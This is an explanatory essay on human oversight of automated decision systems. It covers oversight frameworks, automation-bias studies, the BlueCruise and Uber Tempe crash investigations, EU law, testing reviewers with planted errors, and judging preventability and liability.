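### When design may not be enough

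The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, whatever their designers and operators do. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and operators can't quickly understand. When a system is tightly coupled, one problem leads rapidly to the next, with too little slack for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions of their own, as the protection system at Moerdijk did. Perrow also saw a conflict in how to run such systems, because people on the spot need to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires strict central control.

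Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged this pessimism. They studied "high-reliability organisations", including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous systems with few serious accidents. These organisations train constantly, keep spare capacity and encourage people to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can halt flight operations.

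High-reliability organisations have impressive records, but these don't refute Perrow. An organisation that averages one catastrophe every ten years has about a 5 percent chance of going 30 years without one, so researchers who choose organisations for their good records will include some that were partly lucky. In his 1993 study of US nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record, and he largely agreed with Perrow. High-reliability practices also depend on people having time to notice small problems, which they don't have when an error must be stopped within one second.

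Perrow's argument is strongest when nobody can change a system's complexity or coupling, but designers often can. For example, a 14-day hold loosens the coupling between a wrong notice and a wrongful collection. Leveson, in an interview with the trade magazine Control, blames complexity and coupling for accidents in which no part failed, but she treats them as problems of design and control. Her approach is more useful to a designer, though it can't guarantee finding every dangerous interaction.

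Perrow recommended abandoning only some technologies and improving or restricting others. Not deploying a system is the right choice when its harm would be severe, no agent could stop it in time, and the designer can neither allow more time to stop the harm nor make it less severe. Dobbe adds that writing down the safety constraints can help show when not to use AI at all. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a government fraud-detection system, partly because the law didn't say which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk. Without knowing those facts, a person marked as a risk would have had little chance of showing that the system was wrong.

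The decision also depends on what would replace the system. In the earlier comparison, keeping average caseworkers instead of the program would mean 35 more wrong notices in every 10,000. But a fault in a program can affect thousands of people in one night, while one caseworker's mistake usually affects far fewer. An office should compare the most people each option could wrongly affect in one night, as well as the average error rates. It may be able to let the program look for overpayments and leave every decision to collect money to a person with enough time to make it.

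## How to make a human overseer able to prevent harm

Many designs still depend on an overseer, a person whose job is to watch an automated system and intervene when needed. Appointing overseers doesn't by itself enable them to prevent harm. A caseworker with 400 debt notices to release in two days has the title and the authority, but less than half the time she needs to check every file.

### Four conditions

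*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She must have an action available that makes a real difference (causal power), know enough to see the danger and choose that action (epistemic access), be able to decide on it and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The table applies these conditions to a reviewer of debt notices.

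| Condition | How it could fail | How the office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer's "withhold" button does nothing once the batch has gone to the printer | Withhold a test notice late in the day and see whether the letter still goes out |
| Epistemic access | Her screen shows the debt but not the wage entries behind it | Give her a wrong notice and ask what is wrong with it and what she would do |
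| Self-control | After six hours of reading, she no longer takes in what she reads | Compare the errors she catches in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on how many notices she releases | Find out who sets her targets and whether withholding a notice counts against her |

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control largely overlap with information, time, resources and agency. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who has the first three is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reviewer who could stop a wrong notice but doesn't care to is responsible but not effective, so fitting intentions are a separate requirement.

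A measure that helps meet some conditions can make others harder to meet. If the office requires a written report every time a reviewer overrules the program, she may read more carefully, but she may also release a doubtful notice to avoid writing one.

The definitions require "sufficient" power and knowledge but don't specify how much. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because the amount needed depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to ignore the ranking. The office therefore has to set its own minimum, such as the share of wrong notices that reviewers must catch.

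### Being able to act, and having something practical to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the ability to intervene into oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Oversight capability includes the overseers' authority, skill and willingness, their grasp of the situation, and their coordination with each other. Intervention feasibility depends on how often they have to take the action, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent it is, and what damage a mistaken intervention would do.

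Suppose a reviewer may withhold any notice, but must fill in a ten-minute form each time. This is a small nuisance for one notice a day. If she finds 50 wrong notices in one day, the forms alone would take more than eight hours. She would have the same authority and skill as before, but couldn't use them fast enough. A button that withholds the whole batch would help, but training her would not.

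Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone such as a developer reviews results over days or weeks and changes the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts. A reviewer who reads one notice at a time can't see that the program makes twice as many mistakes about people with two jobs, so she needs a way to report her doubts to someone who reviews all the notices together.

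The framework includes a template for writing down who does what. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally in charge of oversight and each might leave the work to the other. These trials indicate that the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm.

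### A thousand cases and 35 hours

Suppose an office has to review 1,000 cases a day and a proper review takes 6 minutes, which adds up to 100 hours of work. Five reviewers who each spend 7 hours a day on it have 35 hours, or 2.1 minutes per case. If one of them is ill, the time falls to 1.7 minutes. The office would need 15 reviewers to give every case a proper review.

Reviewers in this position have to cut something, and their choice matters a great deal. The figures below assume that 50 of the 1,000 cases are wrong, that a proper review catches 90 percent of the errors it covers, and that a hurried one catches 30 percent.

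| What the five reviewers do | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 cases | 15 | 35 |
| Properly review 350 cases at random | 16 | 34 |
| Properly review the 350 easiest cases, which contain 10 errors | 9 | 41 |
| Properly review the 350 riskiest cases, which contain 40 errors | 36 | 14 |

Whichever approach they choose, the office's records may show that a human reviewed all 1,000 cases.

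Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, watched people deal with a similar shortage. They gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the model's, then realised they could not finish. Afterwards they preferred to check only some answers. Some chose answers with no points or full points, where they expected the model to do worse, and some chose those where a low grade would make a student fail. Others favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

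The study suggests that people revert to their old job unless someone tells them what oversight involves, though it was small and did not measure how many wrong grades the participants caught. One participant reported slipping back into old grading habits because of the way the answers were laid out. Two groups designed screens without an "accept" button for each answer, to discourage users from grading everything again. An office could similarly decide which cases its reviewers should open and tell them they don't have to read the rest, but it would then have to admit that nobody reviews those other cases.

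### Why people with enough time still miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
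|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as they diagnosed each case. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

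An overseer's attention also fades. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She was writing about control rooms, but her point also applies to a driver whose car steers itself.

Over time, overseers can lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres, either before or after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall.

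### Reliable, but not reliable enough

People check an automated system less as it fails less often, which is reasonable when they have other work to do. Some researchers on human control of automation therefore argue that systems that work nearly all the time are the most dangerous. The next table uses invented numbers to show how a more reliable system could cause more harm.

| Wrong notices per 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong notices that go out |
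|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

In the second row, the program makes 60 percent fewer errors than in the first, but more people receive a wrong notice because the reviewer has come to trust it. In the last row, she catches no errors, but this hardly matters. On this argument, an office should not hand a high-stakes decision to a program until it makes considerably fewer errors than a good human expert. Until then, the office should automate only the parts of the work that a program does almost perfectly and give people the rest. New Zealand's accident compensation agency designed its claims program in roughly this way. The program could accept simple claims but could not decline any, so the difficult ones went to staff.

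The argument depends on how fast vigilance falls. If the reviewer in the second row still caught 60 percent of errors, only 8 wrong notices would go out, and the better program would be safer. The argument also gives no general figure for "reliable enough", since one error in 1,000 may be tolerable for debt notices but not for an aircraft. Vigilance may not have to fall so far, either. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people who knew they would have to account for their accuracy showed less automation bias, although later reviewers of the research did not consider the result conclusive.

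### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on certain highways while the driver keeps her hands off the wheel. She has to watch the road and take over when necessary. On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E using it hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact. Moments before each crash, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles.

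The cars were travelling at about 75 and 72 mph. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The NTSB concluded that the separate emergency braking system probably couldn't handle stopped vehicles at highway speed and at night. The drivers were therefore the only ones likely to prevent a collision, but the owner's manual didn't mention the cruise control's limit above 65 mph.

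A camera in the car was supposed to keep drivers attentive. It issued an alert after a driver had looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight, during which a car at these speeds travels more than 160 m. But a brief glance ahead reset the timer. If half a second is long enough to reset it, a driver who looks at her navigation screen for 4 seconds between half-second glances at the road can keep her eyes off the road 89 percent of the time without an alert. In San Antonio, the driver looked away repeatedly, probably at the navigation system, and only briefly at the road.

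The camera also couldn't tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. The Philadelphia driver was probably using her phone. She was also drunk, cannabis may have made her impairment worse, and she was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. She therefore lacked self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, and Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment. In San Antonio, the impaired driver was the one in the stopped Honda.

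The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, which it blamed partly on overreliance on the automation. It criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and for letting them set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. It recommended that Ford's cameras count short glances away from the road over a longer period and detect when a driver is looking at a phone.

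Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's statement is compatible with the Board's criticism, because a monitoring system can work exactly as designed and still let a driver stop watching the road.

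### What European law requires

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

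- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office whose managers punish staff for pressing the stop button has probably failed in this duty, whereas a button that doesn't work is probably the provider's failure. The act sets no minimum review time per case, but it would be hard to call 2.1 minutes adequate support for a review that takes six.

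The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. For AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. A debt program that only follows fixed rules written by people may not count as AI under the act.

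Sterz and colleagues, who examined the text shortly before its final adoption, find the list in Article 14 uneven. Its items range from the concrete, such as a stop button, to the vague, such as a proper understanding of the system. It covers understanding the output but not the input, which a reviewer would have to understand to spot a duplicate wage entry. The act also barely addresses overseers' motivation to do the job well. Awareness of automation bias seems a weak safeguard, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. Technical standards may help them, but a provider that follows a standard could still lose in court.

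### Does oversight protect people or the system?

Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies may do more harm than having none. People often cannot do the oversight these policies require, but a government can still adopt a flawed program and claim that the public is safe because a human is in charge. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do it.

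Defenders of oversight reply that people do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, probably because they had other information about the families. But evidence from the county is mixed. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes staff there who were tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the program's. Sterz and colleagues argue that we shouldn't dismiss oversight before defining what makes it effective. That is a good reason to keep studying it, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence about a particular system, which an office could get only by testing its own reviewers.

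Madeleine Clare Elish objects that after an accident, the human overseer of an automated system takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the company that built it. She calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, found some support for this. They asked people to rate how much each driver was to blame for, or had caused, a pedestrian's death. The car had a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a human or a machine. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian. Participants gave a machine main driver an average rating of 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done the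 same thing in both cases. Humans received higher ratings than the machines they shared control with. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed humans and machines about equally.

These were short written stories, and the difference disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The human in the stories had also made a mistake, so the results don't show that people blame overseers who had no control. The BlueCruise drivers had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and it seems fair to hold the Philadelphia driver responsible for driving drunk. But blaming her does not excuse a design that let her go 27 mph over the limit.

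The four conditions can also be used to answer Elish. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer is not responsible for failing to prevent harm if she lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control through no fault of her own. A reviewer with 2.1 minutes per case could use this in her defence. Her defence would be stronger if she had told her managers in writing beforehand that she had too little time, and kept a copy.

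### Testing an overseer

To find out whether its reviewers prevent harm, an office can plant errors and count how many the reviewers stop in time. For example, it could add three wrong notices to the usual 1,000 each day for 20 working days, 60 in all. The wrong notices should be addressed to invented claimants so that nobody is harmed if one gets through.

| What happened to the planted notice | Number | What the office should look at |
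|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the file | 6 | Staffing, and how reviewers choose files |
| A reviewer opened it but noticed nothing wrong | 4 | Information on the screen, training, automation bias |
| A reviewer noticed the error too late to stop the letter | 5 | The time and effort it takes to withhold a notice |
| A reviewer stopped it in time | 45 | |

The reviewers noticed 50 of the 60 planted errors (83 percent) but stopped only 45 (75 percent). The share stopped is what matters to claimants. With 60 planted errors, the true share stopped could plausibly be from 63 to 84 percent. If reviewers stopped 8 errors in a test of only 10, the plausible range would be 49 to 94 percent, so a short test gives only a very rough estimate.

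The planted errors should resemble real ones, including notices that look correct on screen but rest on wrong wage records. They should also be rare, because reviewers who find an error every few minutes will become more alert than they are on a normal day. For the same reason, continuing to plant a few errors indefinitely may keep reviewers more attentive. The office also has to count the correct notices that reviewers withhold, because a reviewer who withheld every notice would stop all 60 planted errors but be of no use.

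For emergencies, the office can run unannounced, timed drills. Suppose staff have 10 minutes to halt the program after an alert, and in ten drills they take 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 12 and 15 minutes. They were too late in two of the ten drills, even though their average of 7.5 minutes is within the limit. Some drills should take place at night or when the most experienced person is away, and staff should use the real stop control on a copy of the system, so that the drill also tests the control. To check for loss of skill, the office can have reviewers decide some cases each month without seeing the program's answer.

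The office then has to decide whether the result is good enough. If the program makes 50 errors in every 1,000 notices and reviewers stop 75 percent of those errors, 12 or 13 people a day still receive a wrong notice.

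## How to judge whether a past accident was preventable

A benefits office can plant wrong notices and count how many its reviewers stop. After a real accident, an investigator has only one case to study and already knows how it ended. A fixed procedure makes it harder to start from the outcome and settle on whoever was closest to it:

1. Fix the timeline from records made at the time.
2. List every agent that could have changed the outcome, including those who acted months earlier and the person who was hurt.
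3. For each agent and starting moment, work out the intervention window, what the agent could have known, what it could have done, and at what cost.
4. Change that agent's action, leave the other agents' choices as they were, and work out what would have happened.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions.
6. Report a separate verdict for each agent and starting moment, and say how uncertain it is.

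### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the automated system did |
|---|---|---|
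| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
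| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

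Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

A rough calculation shows how much each restriction mattered. It assumes that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency.

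| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking within Uber's limits, without the one-second delay | 35 mph |
| The same, with braking that builds up four times as fast | 23 mph |
| The hardest braking the road allowed (9 m/s²), at full strength at once | The car stops just short |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, and the system as built could not have prevented the crash. To stop in time within Uber's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

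Uber's engineers could have built the self-driving software differently. In a simulation that Uber ran for the NTSB, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Braking of about 2.5 m/s² would have been enough, which is normal in city traffic. But the engineers already knew about this crash when they wrote the new software, so the simulation is better evidence of what was technically possible than of what they would have thought to do beforehand.

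### The operator's window

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. Herzberg was in her line of sight throughout, but the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 m away and entering the straight section.

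The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure looks cautious, because it seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed, and a calculation based on distance gives the operator about 2.6 seconds.

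The next table varies her delay and how hard she brakes, for a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph).

| Delay after entering the straight | Hard braking (9 m/s²) | Weaker braking (7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Stops 22 m short | Stops 15 m short |
| 2.5 s | Stops 2 m short | Hits her at 18 mph |
| 3.0 s | Hits her at 27 mph | Hits her at 32 mph |

An operator with a delay of 1.5 seconds would have stopped comfortably, so the verdict depends less on the braking than on how well she could have seen Herzberg. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. If the operator could not have seen her any sooner, a delay of 1.5 seconds would have led to a collision at about 35 mph.

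Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving toward the crash site could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so an unsuspecting driver would probably have noticed Herzberg later.

### Agents with more time

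Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off when its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The variations weren't necessarily equally likely and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, so 17 out of 20 shouldn't be read as the probability of avoiding the crash. In a separate track test, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that the car could avoid a dummy or slow down greatly before hitting it. Uber solved the radar and braking conflicts within nine months of the crash.

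Uber's managers had removed the second operator from each car about five months before the crash, which let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators per car. A second person would probably have noticed Herzberg or objected to the television show. Managers could also have watched more of the video from the camera that faced the operator. On the crash trip, she was looking down towards her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She had completed the route 73 times before, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos. Whether a review would have prevented the crash depends on whether she had behaved this way on earlier trips.

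Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing with an operator on board. The state clearly had the power to intervene, since the governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. It is harder to tell what a review of Uber's plans would have changed. Pennsylvania's guidance now asks for a second operator or enhanced training at speeds over 25 mph. Because officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced this guidance, it is weak evidence of what a regulator would have demanded in 2017.

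The list should also include the city of Tempe and Herzberg herself. A decorative brick area in the median looked like a footpath leading to the road, although signs prohibited crossing. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the accident. It could have done so earlier, but it had no record of a pedestrian death or injury there in ten years.

| Agent | Starting moment | Possible action | Would it have prevented the death? |
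|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system, as built | 5.6 seconds before | Brake | No, because it did not predict her path in time |
| Operator | 3.9 seconds before | Watch the road and brake | Very likely, if visibility was as good as investigators found |
| Operator | 1 second before | Brake or steer | Almost certainly not |
| Herzberg | Before she entered the traffic lanes | Wait, or use the crosswalk 380 feet away | Yes, though methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement |
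| Uber's engineers | Months before | Keep Volvo's braking on, or keep track of objects whose classification changes | Very likely |
| Uber's managers | Five months before | Keep the second operator | Probably |
| City of Tempe | Years before | Remove the apparent footpath | Unclear, since she might have crossed anyway |
| Arizona | From 2015 | Require and review a safety plan | Unclear, since reviewers might have approved Uber's plan |

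The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It then listed Uber's failures, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. That order is compatible with the table but doesn't follow from it. Someone who wanted to prevent the next crash could reasonably put Uber first, because changes at Uber would protect people from every inattentive operator in its cars.

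### Knowing how it ended

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. It can make readers of the timeline quicker to agree with the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, who called the crash "predictable and avoidable". In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those he had told that the British won gave it about 57 percent. In another experiment, people who knew the outcome couldn't set it aside even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

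Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that the care was appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

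In the Tempe case, the software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact and classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path. It must have detected many such vehicles on every trip, so this detection was not yet a sign of danger, even though it looks like a missed warning in hindsight. The system's intervention window therefore opened later.

What Uber knew before the crash is better evidence for Landsberg's claim. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation Uber had trained them for. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. An investigator can rely on such facts more safely than on anyone's later sense that the crash was bound to happen.

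### When reviewers disagree

Hospitals have studied the reliability of these judgements more closely than most industries have. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors caused up to 98,000 preventable deaths a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* points out that the studies behind this estimate did not define "preventable" or formally test how reliable the judgements were.

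Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) examined that reliability by having 14 internists conduct 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). The reviewers rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*.

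The reviewers often disagreed about which deaths were preventable. Hayward and Hofer estimated the reliability of two reviewers' combined rating at 0.34, where 1 would mean that differences in the ratings came entirely from differences between the cases. A standard formula gives about 0.2 for one reviewer and 0.56 for the average of five, and reaching 0.8 would take about 16 reviewers. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that most estimates of preventable hospital deaths used only one to three reviewers per case.

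Reviewers can overcount preventable deaths even when they make errors in both directions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer recognises 14 of them but wrongly calls 5 percent of the other 980, or 49 deaths, preventable. The reviewer reports 63 preventable deaths, more than three times the true number.

The answer also depends on which harm the reviewers consider. After adjusting for variation among reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care, only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health. A reply in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, objects that this is irrelevant to safety, because the purpose of analysing an accident is to protect later patients. That is a good reason to study an error even if the patient would soon have died. But an official deciding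 where to spend money needs to know how many people a change would save, and for how long.

### Counting truck crashes

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration makes thousands of these judgements in its Crash Preventability Determination Program. A truck or bus company can ask the agency to review any of 21 types of crash. In many of these, another driver hit the truck or bus, for example from behind or while driving the wrong way. Other types include collisions with animals and, since late 2024, any crash for which a video shows what happened.

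The company must submit the police report and can add photographs, video or other evidence. The agency then classes the crash as preventable, not preventable or undecided. A crash is preventable if a driver with normal judgement and foresight could have seen that it might happen and avoided it by steps within the driver's control, without risking another kind of accident. This test covers whether the crash was foreseeable, what the driver could have done and some of the risk of acting, but not decisions by the vehicle's manufacturer or the road authority.

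The agency has found well over 90 percent of eligible crashes not preventable. The figure is a poor guide to truck crashes in general, because in most of the eligible types the truck driver is unlikely to have been at fault, and companies have little reason to submit a crash they expect the agency to find preventable. "Not preventable" also applies only to the truck driver, not to whoever hit the truck.

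Still, the program has some advantages over the hospital reviews. The agency names the agent, publishes its test and allows for an undecided result. A crash in which a parked truck was hit from behind is also much easier to judge than the death of a seriously ill patient.

### Getting more reliable verdicts

People can't ignore an outcome they know, so it is better not to tell reviewers how a case ended. An investigator could give them Uber's testing plan from autumn 2017, with the company's name removed, alongside plans from companies that had no serious crash. The reviewers would estimate each plan's chance of killing someone within a year. If they rated Uber's plan no worse than the others, the claim that its managers should have foreseen the death would be weaker. Reviewers may recognise a famous case, so this works best for less well-known accidents.

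Several reviewers should judge each case independently before they discuss it, because a confident colleague can persuade the others without making them more accurate. Sixteen reviewers would be too expensive for most cases, but an office could use three for routine accidents and add more when those three disagree or the stakes are high. All reviewers of a case need to judge the same agent from the same starting moment.

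Reviewers should also give probabilities. Suppose they think a call from the caseworker to the employer would have had a 30 percent chance of stopping each of 40 wrong debt notices. If they could answer only yes or no, they would call none of the 40 preventable. But if their estimates are right, calls would have stopped about 12.

### From preventability to liability

In a US negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was closely enough connected to the breach. Evidence that the defendant could have prevented the harm mainly helps to show causation. Whether the defendant took reasonable care is a separate question, which depends on the standard of comparison and the cost of precautions.

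No court had to decide these questions for Uber in the Tempe case, because the company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Only the operator received a criminal penalty, although Uber could very likely have prevented the death too.

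Negligence also depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, which can depend on how precisely one describes it. It was easy to foresee that a test car might hit someone crossing away from a crosswalk, but much harder to foresee that software would classify a woman with a bicycle alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle until it was too late. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects AI developers to use the more precise kind of description in their defence, particularly when an autonomous agent causes harm in a way nobody had seen before.

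Abungu argues that this unpredictability is partly the developers' own doing, because they often choose designs that perform better but are harder to understand. He proposes a three-part approach for personal injuries:

- Courts should keep existing rules on foreseeability where these already favour injured people.
- When deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care, they should rely on broad categories. They could treat it as foreseeable, for example, that an autonomous agent may injure someone through malfunction or misuse.
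- They should still examine the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer breached that duty and whether the injury was too remote.

Arizona's courts already leave foreseeability out of the question of duty and consider it at later stages, where a jury usually decides it. Abungu's main change would therefore matter more in the many states that still consider foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty.

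One objection is that an opaque design may be the safer choice. If a car that nobody fully understands kills half as many people as one that engineers can explain, it seems wrong to hold the design against its developer. Abungu's approach partly answers this objection, since a developer that owes a duty can still show that it took reasonable care. But the developer would then have to defend more cases in full, which is expensive even when it wins.

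Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, liability depends less on what the manufacturer could have foreseen. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.

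The directive also makes proof easier in complex cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its connection to the damage, the claimant only has to show that these are likely. The court must then presume them, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. This would help a family that knows a car failed to brake but can't reconstruct why its software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian.

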